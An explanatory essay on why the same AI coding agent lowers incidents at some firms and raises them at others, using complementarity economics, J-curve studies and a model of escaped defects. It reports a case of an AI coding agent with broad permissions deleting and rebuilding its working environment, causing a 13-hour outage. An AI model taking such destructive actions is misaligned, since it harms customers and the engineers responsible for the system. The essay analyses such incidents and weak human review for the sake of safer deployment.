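# Why identical AI agents make some organizations safer and others more accident-prone

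## How can one AI agent have opposite effects on safety?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as changing code or settings, with limited human direction. In software companies, where most of the evidence comes from, an agent typically receives a task in plain language, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands to check the result and submits the edit for approval. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a July 2026 report for DX, a firm that measures software developers' productivity, Justin Reock reported that AI tools wrote 52.7% of code across more than 500 organizations, up from 24% in late 2025.

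Some organizations that have adopted AI agents report fewer failures in their live systems than before, and others report more. This is odd if the agents are the same, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to use one on a system that customers rely on.

Two agents are identical only if they run the same version of the same model with the same tools and permissions. Two firms that buy the same product may therefore have different agents, because one may give the agent access to live systems while the other lets it only propose changes. Permissions limit how much harm an agent can do. In December 2025, a cost calculator for Amazon Web Services customers went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Gergely Orosz (2026) quotes the Financial Times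 on the outage and suspects that an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions. The same model could not have deleted anything if it had been allowed only to propose changes.

Everything outside the agent can vary from firm to firm. One firm's code is two years old and tidy, while another's is twenty years old and nobody fully understands it. Firms also differ in what tests they have written, who reviews changes, which tasks they give the agent and what documentation it reads before it starts. All of this belongs to the deployer, the organization that uses an AI agent, not the developer that built it.

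### One change, from proposal to live system

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to let customers combine two discount codes. The agent edits three files and introduces a fault that applies the discount a second time if a customer reloads the payment page.

The agent submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed code change that has to pass checks and review before anyone merges it into the main code. Automated tests run first, using small programs to check that the software does what it should. A test that reloads the payment page would fail and stop the fault, but if nobody at the shop has written one, every test passes. The agent can write its own tests, but if it overlooked the reload when writing the code, it may well overlook it again when writing the test.

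Next, a person reviews the change. An engineer who remembers an earlier problem with reloads might stop it here. Whether reviewers catch the problem depends on what they know, how much time they have and how much they have to read. In DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), a recorded discussion of the July data, Reock says the average pull request has grown from 42 to 72 lines of code, and Brian Houck, a scientist at DX, expects reviewers to approve larger ones without careful review more often.

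Once the change has passed review, the shop merges and releases it, and the fault becomes an escaped defect, meaning one that has passed every check and reached the live system. Later safeguards can only limit the damage. In a staged release, the shop sends the new version to a small share of customers first, perhaps 1%. Monitoring software checks for signs of trouble, such as a drop in the average value of an order. A drop among 1% of customers may be too small to notice in the overall average, so a staged release protects the shop only if it monitors those customers separately. When an alarm goes off, engineers either restore the previous version (a rollback) or write a quick repair (a hotfix), but neither recovers the money the shop has already given away.

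Tests and reviewers protect an organization only from changes submitted through pull requests. An agent with direct access to live settings can bypass both and cause an outage.

### Measuring harm, and measuring something else

The catch rate is the share of defects found and stopped before release. If people and agents at the shop introduce 200 defects in a year and the checks stop 180, the catch rate is 90% and 20 defects escape. The true rate is hard to know because a firm cannot count escaped defects it has not noticed yet.

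An incident is an unplanned event in a live system that harms users, data or service. The double discount becomes an incident once it costs the shop money or causes an error in a customer's order. A defect in a feature that nobody uses may remain in the live system for years without causing an incident. Some incidents, such as power failures, involve no defective change.

Firms more often track the change failure rate, the share of released changes that cause a failure and need repair or reversal. Definitions differ a little. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, written by Nathen Harvey for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, counts deployments that need immediate intervention. *AI-assisted engineering*, a late-2025 report by Laura Tacho, then DX's chief technology officer, counts changes. One deployment can carry a dozen changes, so the two measures can differ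 for the same firm.

Harm can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. At a change failure rate of 4%, a firm that makes 500 releases a year has 20 failed ones. If agents help it make 1,000 releases at the same failure rate, its customers experience 40 failures. The rate also doesn't measure severity, so a release that engineers reverse within two minutes counts the same as one that loses a day of orders. Recovery time, which Harvey lists as a separate measure, partly reflects severity, and in Reock's July data recovery times had gradually lengthened.

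Proxies such as code complexity, pull request size and developers' own opinion of quality are further removed from harm, but people use them because they expect them to change with it. They are easy to collect, and much of the research on AI coding tools relies on them. However, they do not always move together. Reock found that between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, developers' ratings of how easy their code was to understand and modify rose by 3.8%, while their confidence that a change would not break anything fell by 6.1%. Those two scores used to rise and fall together. Anyone using just one of them as a proxy for safety would have concluded that safety was improving or declining depending on which they chose.

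### The claim that some firms doubled their incidents and others halved them

In a keynote at the Pragmatic Summit in San Francisco on 11 February 2026, Tacho presented DX's data on AI in software teams. Tacho said some organizations were facing twice as many customer-facing incidents, while others were seeing 50% fewer. Tacho argued that AI multiplies whatever is already there, so firms with a healthy way of working got healthier and dysfunctional ones became "dysfunctional faster". Orosz, who hosted the event, quotes the passage at length in *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (2026). *The Pragmatic Summit 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes, summarizes the results as "Same tools, different outcomes" and records the same two figures.

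This claim is a good reason to ask the question, because it states the puzzle about as directly as anyone has and concerns incidents rather than a proxy. But it can't answer the question, because the published account doesn't give the sample size, period or method. "Twice as many" could mean twice the firm's own earlier count or twice that of its peers, and it's unclear whether the count allows for a rise in the number of releases. The finding is informative if DX rated each firm's health before the firm adopted AI, but close to a tautology if someone labelled firms "healthy" after seeing their incident numbers.

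DX's written reports are more open about method, but they measure defects and failed releases, which are related to customer-facing incidents without being the same thing. Tacho's late-2025 report compared change failure rates at 435 companies between July and mid-October 2025 with their level before AI. Some companies had improved and others had got markedly worse, and Tacho warned readers that there was no "average experience" to expect. The report also didn't hold the agent constant, because it pooled developers who used GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and other tools, some of them closer to autocomplete than to an agent. The next report in the series, DX's *AI-assisted engineering* (2026), covers October 2025 to January 2026, the months just before the keynote, and mentions teams with a 50% increase in defects.

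### What an average hides

Suppose two firms each had 10 incidents last year, and both then adopt the same agent. Incidents double to 20 at the first firm and halve to 5 at the second, so the average rises by 25%, from 10 to 12.5. A manager who read only the average would expect safety to get slightly worse and would miss that incidents could double or halve.

A similar pattern has appeared in data on failed releases. *AI's impact on quality* (Reock, October 2025) analyzed about 43,000 engineers at nearly 100 companies, comparing developers who used AI with those who did not. On average, the change failure rate was almost the same, lower by 0.11% among the AI users. At individual companies, the results ranged from nearly 2 percentage points better to almost 3 points worse. For a firm at the typical industry rate of 4%, 2 points better means half as many failed releases per hundred, and 3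 points worse means 75% more. By the July 2026 report, the outliers had reached about 3 points in either direction.

Most of the headline figures about AI and software reliability are averages of this sort, or are even less informative about any one firm. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports from two years of data on 22,000 developers that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes DORA's research as finding that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. Both statements could be true even if many firms had fewer incidents than before. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that four in five organizations have had an outage because of AI code. That figure counts every firm that has had at least one such outage, including any that now have fewer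 outages in total than when people wrote all their code.

The opposite mistake is to read too much into the spread, because incidents are rare enough for counts to vary widely by chance. If a firm's incidents arrive at random, at a steady average of ten a year, the count in one year will be at least double that of another about one time in twelve, and half or less about equally often, even though nothing at the firm has changed. Among 400 such firms, about thirty would see their incidents at least double and about thirty would see them fall by at least half. The published account does not rule out that DX's keynote figures rest on a few extreme cases like these out of several hundred, though DX may have had firmer grounds for them. A convincing test would have to pick out firms of an identifiable kind beforehand and show that their incidents tend to change in the same direction.

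### One explanation and three rivals

A possible explanation, drawn from economic research on why computers paid off in some firms and not in others, is that a tool's effect depends on what else the organization has invested in. For agents, those investments would include good tests, reviewers with time to review, and a quick way to reverse a bad release. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that each raises the benefit of the other. Some complements may also be preconditions, so that adopting the agent without them makes safety worse.

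Some weak evidence suggests that an AI agent's effect on safety depends on the organization around it. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, describes AI as an amplifier of an organization's strengths and dysfunctions. These findings reflect perceptions, and incident records might show something different. At Amazon, an internal note that Orosz quotes from the Financial Times listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, among the factors behind a run of outages at the retail business. The company then told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back releases as the volume of code changes grew,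 according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Engineers at both companies evidently think that the agent's surroundings matter. Their belief is some evidence, but neither company compared the same agent with and without the safeguards.

Three other explanations would fit the same pattern. The agents may not be identical, since firms buy different products, run different versions and grant different permissions. Firms may also report failures differently. A firm that starts logging every small failure when it adopts an agent will appear to get worse, while one that logs only disasters will appear safe. Or the firms with good results may have been better all along. This explanation gets some support from Reock, who says the wide spread in failure rates existed before AI and has only grown, and from Houck, who suspects that a firm's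 industry, its programming languages and the age of its code explain part of the spread.

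## Why did the same computers pay off in some firms and not in others?

Economists once faced a similar puzzle about computers. Between 1977 and 1989, computer investment per white-collar worker in the service sector rose several hundred percent, yet output per worker barely changed on the usual measures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. When researchers obtained data on individual firms in the early 1990s, computers did appear to raise output, but by more in some firms than in others. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, report that when they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the estimated benefit of computers fell by about half, while the estimates for other capital and for labour changed only slightly. They concluded that slow-changing features of a firm, such as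 how it organizes work, strongly influence how much it benefits from its computers.

Nearly all of this research measured output, costs or stock-market value, so whether its findings extend to accidents is a separate question.

### Changes that are worth more together

Suppose a firm has two yes-or-no choices: whether to install computers, and whether to reorganize work so that teams make more of their own decisions. Let f(1,0) be its yearly profit with computers and no reorganization, f(0,1) its profit with reorganization and no computers, f(1,1) its profit with both, and f(0,0) its profit with neither. The two changes are complements if

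f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0)

The left side is what computers add at a firm that has reorganized, and the right side is what they add at a firm that has not. So computers must be worth at least as much with the reorganization as without it. If the two sides are equal, neither change affects the value of the other, so the interesting case is when the left side is larger. Rearranging the terms gives f(1,1) − f(1,0) ≥ f(0,1) − f(0,0), so reorganizing is also worth at least as much with computers as without them.

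The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts brought this idea into the study of firms in 1990. The idea also applies to choices of degree, such as how much to spend on training. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of later research, describes their general version as a system in which doing more of one thing raises the return from doing more of another.

Suppose a firm's profit is $10 million with neither change, $9 million with computers alone, $9.5 million with reorganization alone and $13 million with both. Computers raise profit by $3.5 million if the firm has reorganized and lower it by $1 million if it hasn't. A firm that tries one change at a time will see its profit drop and will probably go back, even though both changes together would have added $3 million. With ten or twenty interlocking practices, trial and error is even less likely to find the better combination,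 so firms tend to end up with either most of the new practices or few of them.

A fall in the price of computers can set off a much larger change, because buying computers gives a firm more reason to reorganize, and reorganizing gives it more reason to buy computers. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, this feedback moves firms from mass production to flexible manufacturing as information technology (IT) gets cheaper.

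Computers and reorganization can be complements even if computers alone raise profit. If profit with computers alone were $11 million instead of $9 million, computers would still add more at a reorganized firm ($3.5 million) than at one that had not reorganized ($1 million), but every firm that bought them would gain. Complementarity by itself predicts only that firms will benefit by different amounts. For it to explain why incidents doubled at some of DX's firms and halved at others, the tool would have to cause a loss wherever the complement is missing, which would make the complement a precondition for gaining from the tool.

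Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical products manufacturer, under the pseudonym MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of products. At about the same time, it stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. The results were disappointing at first because workers kept habits from the old machines. One worker said the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. This had been good advice for the old machines, but the new ones could switch products easily, so the habit wasted their flexibility and piled up half-finished stock.

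Managers eventually moved the new equipment to a new site with hand-picked young employees who knew little about the old methods. Productivity rose so much that they ordered the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. Competitors could buy similar machines, but they would have had to work out the new methods themselves. The same equipment gave poor results and then good ones, but MacroMed changed its workers along with its methods, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

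### Two tests, and how good management can pass both

Economists usually test for complements in two ways. They check whether firms adopt the practices together more often than one would expect from their size and industry. If computers and reorganization are worth more together, firms that know their own interests should tend to have both or neither. They also compare performance, by estimating

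f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0)

which is positive if the practices are worth more together than the sum of each alone.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) applied both tests to large US firms and found signs that IT, reorganized work, and new products and services complement one another. They surveyed about 400 firms, although *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* reports that their main estimates used 250. Firms with more IT delegated more decisions to individuals and teams. They also had better-educated staff and gave education more weight when hiring.

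Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that firms in the top half for both IT and decentralization were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one of them. This comparison leaves out the firms with neither, which the formula needs. More directly, 1% more IT was associated with a percentage gain in output that was 13% larger at firms with above-average decentralization than at the median firm. Investors also seemed to value IT more at decentralized firms, where a dollar of IT capital was associated with $2 to $5 more market value than at centralized ones.

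A firm with good managers could pass both tests even if the practices were not complements. Some managers like to try every new idea and others avoid them all, so computers and teams could appear in the same firms because of the managers' temperament. Brynjolfsson and Hitt raise this problem and suggest ruling it out by looking at performance, since a manager who merely follows fashion should not get better results. But a manager who is both open to new ideas and good at the job would.

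For example, suppose computers and reorganization each add 2% to output, whether or not a firm has the other. Suppose also that well-managed firms produce 10% more than others whatever equipment they have, and that they are the only firms to make both changes. Compared with firms that have made neither change, those with one will produce 2% more and those with both will produce about 14% more. The formula gives 14 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 10. A researcher who could not observe management quality would therefore report a large complementarity that did not exist.

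Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analyzed this problem more generally. The direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on whether firms that benefit unusually from one practice, for reasons the researcher cannot see, also benefit unusually from the other. Under some plausible assumptions, several tests err in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would hope. There is also evidence that better firms buy better technology. In research that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite, factories with advanced manufacturing equipment were more productive than others, but they had often been more productive before they installed it.

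More convincing evidence comes from cases where a firm acquires one of the complements for reasons that have little to do with how good the firm already was. Takeovers are an imperfect example. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that US-owned businesses in Europe got more output from their IT than businesses owned by other multinationals did. At the time, productivity in IT-heavy industries was growing faster in the United States than in Europe. US-owned businesses in Europe shared in those gains, which they should not have done if the cause had been something about America itself, such as its regulations or its customers.

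In an earlier version of the study, Bloom and colleagues also found that establishments used IT more productively after a US multinational took them over, while establishments that looked the same in the data but were taken over by other multinationals did not. This is better evidence than a comparison of different firms because it follows the same establishments through a change of owner. The other takeovers also show that a change of owner alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

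*Americans Do IT Better* attributes most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", meaning how firms promote, reward and dismiss staff. Good management complemented IT, because it raised the return on IT and not just output in general. American firms may still have chosen establishments that were about to improve anyway, in ways the data did not record.

### Medical records that cut costs in some places and raised them in others

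In all these studies, firms without the complement might simply have gained less. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) found a case where the effect changed sign. They studied the operating costs of US hospitals between 1996 and 2009, as many adopted electronic medical records. Basic systems gather a patient's test results and history in one file, help with diagnosis or replace paper order forms. In more advanced ones, doctors enter their notes and orders directly, and the software can warn them about dangerous drug reactions. A typical urban hospital could expect to pay $3 million to $9 million for installation and around $1 million a year for maintenance.

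Hospitals that adopted these systems did not save money on average, and in many of the comparisons their costs rose. Dranove and colleagues separated hospitals by how heavily local industry used IT. In IT-intensive areas, costs were 3.4% lower from the third year after a hospital adopted a basic system. For advanced systems they were 2.2% lower, though that estimate was only marginally significant. In other areas costs rose by as much as 4%, and hospitals in unfavourable conditions still had higher costs after six years. In effect, hospitals needed plenty of local IT expertise to save money.

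The local supply of people who knew hospital software seems to be part of the explanation. Where other local hospitals employed many IT staff, a hospital with a basic system saved 4.1%, but a concentration of IT workers in other industries brought no extra benefit. Hospitals that already had substantial software experience also avoided much of the initial rise in costs from advanced systems. Inexperienced hospitals caught up with them within three years, so an organization can build this experience itself fairly quickly, which is much easier than moving to an area with more IT workers.

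The study accounts for unseen good management better than the surveys of large firms do. It follows each hospital over time, so a hospital that was always cheaper to run would not distort the result. Managers also have little say over how much IT other local employers use, so a good manager is unlikely to be responsible for both the software and the favourable location.

The main remaining risk is that costs in IT-intensive areas were already changing differently for some other reason. Dranove and colleagues checked for this by predicting adoption from factors such as a hospital's distance from software vendors, and the result still held. But they did not know how heavily staff used the software or how well each hospital had installed it. Hospitals also bought from different vendors, so some of the difference could come from the systems themselves.

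How thoroughly a hospital adopted the software may also have mattered. Dranove and colleagues describe an earlier study by Borzekowski, covering 1987 to 1994, in which hospitals with the most thoroughly automated systems cut costs by up to 5% within five years, while costs rose at hospitals with less automated systems. None of these figures measures what happened to patients. A hospital can save money while treating people worse, so the effect of new software on hospital deaths needs separate evidence.

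### Losses first, gains later

Even the hospitals that eventually saved money took time to do so. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because productivity dips after adoption before it rises, tracing a rough J on a graph. They associate it with general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electric motors and computers, which have many uses and need many other changes before they pay off. Electric motors, for instance, let engineers put machines wherever the work required, but factories got the full benefit only after they redesigned the flow of work.

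The dip has two possible causes, and the first is accounting. Suppose a factory with 100 workers assigns 10 of them to redesign its processes for a year. Output falls by about 10% while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls, even though the factory is building something valuable. When the redesign starts to raise output, the accounts show no new investment, so productivity seems to jump. The second possible cause is real disruption, in which people make mistakes with the new system, old routines stop working and materials pile up between steps. Disruption is more worrying for safety, because an accounting error does not harm customers.

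Brynjolfsson and Hitt found a similar delay in data on more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the benefits of computers were about equal to their costs. Over longer periods, the measured benefits were two to eight times as large. They also cite research in which each dollar of IT capital was associated with $5 to $20 of stock-market value, and suggest that a typical firm had built up $4 to $19 of other assets, such as new processes and trained staff, for every dollar of IT. But a firm's market value also reflects how good its managers are, so the upper end of that range probably overstates the other assets that computers require.

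McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in the use of AI by US manufacturers. They used a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and separate records on about 55,000 firms going back to 2012. The AI included machine vision, forecasting and robots that learn, and predated today's chatbots and agents. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021. They measured productivity, profit and growth, but not accidents.

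Their results show how much good firms can distort a simple comparison. They measured AI use in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely plants differ from one another. A plant with one standard deviation more AI seemed to produce about 10% more value. This advantage practically disappeared once they accounted for the plant's size, industry and other factors. When they also accounted for its management practices, age and the value of its equipment, the plant was 1.3% less productive than similar ones.

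A separate comparison followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017 and found that productivity fell by about 2% for each standard deviation of AI use. A third method gave a much larger loss, about 44%. It relied on the fact that plants used more AI if their managers did not list a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. McElheran and colleagues argue that this expertise would affect productivity only through AI use, which is plausible but impossible to prove. The estimate applies to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise. These plants are about 3% of the sample and much less digitized than average, so the 44% loss is not what to expect at a typical plant.

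The losses seem to reflect changes in production and not just accounting, since plants that used more AI built up more half-finished stock, bought more robots and cut staff. The later gains are smaller and less certain. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had about 0.8% higher employment growth and 0.3% higher growth in output per worker by 2021. These figures leave out firms that did not survive, including any that failed because adoption went badly, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects could be less favourable than they estimate.

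Older plants had the largest losses. In the third comparison, the extra loss from AI was about 68% at plants at least 25 years old, with a margin of error from roughly 20% to 87%, while younger plants had no clear loss. The older plants also gave up some of their structured management practices, which are routines for setting targets, tracking production and finding the causes of problems. Fewer of their ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The new systems seem to have displaced routines that had let people on the factory floor report what was going wrong.

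How much of the loss came from dropping these practices is uncertain. The April 2025 version of the paper put the share at roughly a third, and the December 2025 version raised it to roughly half. The higher figure comes from dividing the 32% loss that abandoning the practices would cause by the total loss of 68%. But losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32% of its productivity would have to lose more than half of what remains to end up 68% down. With compounding, the same estimates give a share of about 35%, so a third is the safer figure. Even this estimate is indirect, because McElheran and colleagues took the effect of the practices on productivity from other research, including an experiment in Indian factories.

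The finding complicates Tacho's claim that AI multiplies whatever is already there. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that plants with structured production management were more likely to use AI, as one would expect if the two were complements. Yet at older plants, adopting AI weakened those practices. An organization can evidently have practices that complement AI when it buys the technology and lose them as a result, so anyone who checks its working methods only before adoption would miss the loss.

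Management practices that complement one technology may not complement the next. Tougher people management helped American firms in Europe get more from their computers, but in the 2021 survey, plants that tied pay to targets and quickly dismissed weak performers used slightly less AI than others. That result is about adoption and doesn't show whether those plants gained more or less from AI.

A J-curve could also explain some of the spread in DX's figures. At the time of Tacho's late-2025 report, some companies had probably just started using AI tools and others had been using them for a year or more. Two firms on the same path could then seem to have opposite results. If so, some of the firms that got worse will recover as they adapt. That recovery isn't certain, though, since some of the hospitals were still paying more six years after they installed the software.

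## When does an agent add accidents rather than remove them?

Complements can explain opposite effects on safety only if the agent does damage where they are missing, and a simple model of accidents shows when that happens. For accidents that begin with a faulty change, the expected harm in a month is

expected harm = changes × share defective × (1 − catch rate) × harm per escaped defect

The first three terms together give the number of escaped defects, and the last converts that number into money, lost hours or whatever else the firm wants to avoid. An agent can alter all four. It makes an organization safer only if

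(changes after ÷ before) × (share defective after ÷ before) × (share of defects escaping after ÷ before) × (harm per escaped defect after ÷ before) < 1

where "before" and "after" refer to adopting the agent. The third ratio uses the share of defects that escape, not the share caught. A rise in the catch rate from 80% to 95% sounds modest, but it cuts the escaping share from 20% to 5%, which is enough to offset four times as many changes.

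### The same agent at a firm with and without good tests

A hypothetical firm makes 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them defective. Its reviewers catch 80% of the 50 defects, so 10 escape. The firm then adopts an agent that doubles its monthly changes to 2,000. The defect rate stays at 5%, so there are now 100 defects to catch.

Suppose the reviewers can still read only 1,000 changes and the firm releases the rest unread. They catch 80% of the defects in the half they read, or 40% of all defects, so 60 of the 100 escape. The product of the four ratios is 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6. Doubling the number of reviewers brings the catch rate back to 80%, but 20 defects still escape, twice the original 10. The firm has to catch 90% of defects to break even. If it builds strong automated tests that raise the catch rate to 95%, only 5 escape.

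The firm could also build the test pipeline without adopting the agent. In this example it would then catch 84% of its 50 defects, and 8 would escape.

| Escaped defects per month | Without the test pipeline | With the test pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 10 | 8 |
| With the agent | 60 | 5 |

The agent prevents 3 escaped defects a month at a firm that has the pipeline and adds 50 at a firm that does not. The agent and the pipeline are therefore complements: each is more useful with the other. The pipeline is also a precondition for the agent to reduce defects at all.

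Whether the agent makes a firm with the pipeline safer depends largely on the assumption that the pipeline catches 95% of defects with the agent and only 84% without it. This gap could arise if people rarely run all the tests and leave old code untested, while the agent runs every test after each edit and writes the missing ones without repeating its own mistakes in them. If the pipeline caught 95% either way, 2.5 defects a month would escape with the pipeline alone, and adding the agent would double that to 5. The agent and the pipeline would still be complements, because the agent would add 2.5 escaped defects with the pipeline and 50 without it, but it would make firms less safe in both cases. A firm that introduced both at once would see its escaped defects fall from 10 to 5 and might credit the agent, even though the pipeline alone would have cut them to 2.5.

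Whether the firm breaks even also depends on the remaining ratios. If the agent halved the share of changes that were defective, the firm would break even at its old catch rate of 80%. If faster rollbacks halved the harm from each escaped defect, doubling the reviewers would be enough to break even. If the agent tripled the number of changes instead of doubling it, the firm would need to catch 93% of defects.

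### More changes than reviewers can read

Overload harms safety only if the firm lets changes through anyway. If it holds them until someone has time to read them, no extra defects escape, but it also loses the extra output it bought the agent for. Reviewers could instead skim all 2,000 changes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory for the chance of finding a defect in V minutes of checking:

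chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a defect. Each extra minute of reading yields fewer defects than the one before. If a full reading catches 80% of defects, a reading half as long catches about 55%. Reading every change for half as long would therefore let 45 defects a month escape, compared with 60 if only half of the changes were read in full. That is still more than four times as many as escaped before the agent.

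Real firms run into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

### Why people check less

Reviewers may also take less care because they trust the tool, and up to a point this is sensible. In Lijo's model, people stop checking when another minute of it would save less than a minute of later work on average. Suppose a defect takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. A well-informed reviewer would spend about 16 minutes on a draft with a 20% chance of a defect and about 9 minutes on one with a 5% chance, leaving about a 0.85% chance that a defect escapes in both cases. The better tool therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work safer, at least until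 its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

This is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to greater safety by taking less care. In the accident model, it keeps escaped defects per change constant. If the tool also doubles the number of changes, escaped defects double, even though the tool makes fewer errors and everyone has judged it correctly.

Misjudging the tool is worse. Someone who believes the 20% error rate is 2% would check for only about 4 minutes, and a defect would escape 8.5% of the time, ten times as often as if they knew the true rate. Each task would seem to take about 12 minutes less, but it would take 33.5 minutes more on average, including the time spent on the extra defects.

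People may also check too little because someone else bears the loss when the work is wrong. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker does the checking, but the organization bears most of the loss from errors. Under fairly general assumptions, they prove that the AI makes a worker more valuable to the organization if the worker is good enough at catching its errors, and can make a worker below that threshold less valuable. This can happen even if the worker has no bias or false belief about the AI.

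Their illustrative figures show roughly where such a threshold might lie. The AI gets 65% of tasks right, while the worker alone gets 75% right. The worker redoes any task in which they spot an AI error. If they spot a share φ of the AI's errors, they get 0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75 of the tasks right, which beats working alone only if φ is above about 38%.

Huang and colleagues also apply the model to a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. According to the model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to be as accurate as when working alone. However, the difference in accuracy is only two cases, so it could easily be due to chance.

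Experiments give firmer evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow bad advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. This comparison doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

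Training does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received advice with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Effort matters too, as Lijo's model would predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelling data were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. All these experiments measured accuracy on set tasks, often with many more planted errors than a good tool would make, so a software firm can't use them to estimate how many more incidents to expect.

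The evidence on software developers is weaker because it is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action for which an agent might request permission, such as running a destructive command or reading passwords. Sixty-four percent of the developers often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%.

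Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

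Some reviewers respond to AI by becoming more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what practitioners write about code review, describes two reactions. Some reviewers pay less attention to polished code and pass it faster, while those who distrust AI code review it in more depth. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same authors. Misplaced trust in an agent therefore probably lowers the catch rate at some firms more than at others, which could help explain why their results differ.

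### Agents that check other agents' work

A firm can also use agents to raise the catch rate. Suppose it has doubled its reviewers, who catch 80% of defects, and adds an AI reviewer that catches half of those they miss. The combined catch rate is then 90%, which is the break-even point. But if the people relax because the AI is also checking, and catch only 60%, the combined rate is 80%, the same as without the AI reviewer.

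The kind of defect an AI reviewer catches also matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones. Suppose ten defects escape each month, nine costing $1,000 each and one costing $50,000. If an AI reviewer caught all nine $1,000 defects, escaped defects would fall by 90% but the harm by only 15%, from $59,000 to $50,000. A firm that tracked only its catch rate would greatly overestimate the benefit.

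AI reviewers can also check too little if they overestimate how reliable the work is. Lijo had one AI model check short business briefs that another had drafted from company filings. Each brief contained nine figures. When the reviewer had the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed at least one wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The test used a single reviewing model with costs set out in its instructions, so other AI reviewers might behave differently.

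### When AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

Finding a fault prevents harm only if someone then repairs it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's AI models to search for security flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on such flaws. On 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. In the preceding eight weeks, the total number of suspected flaws grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

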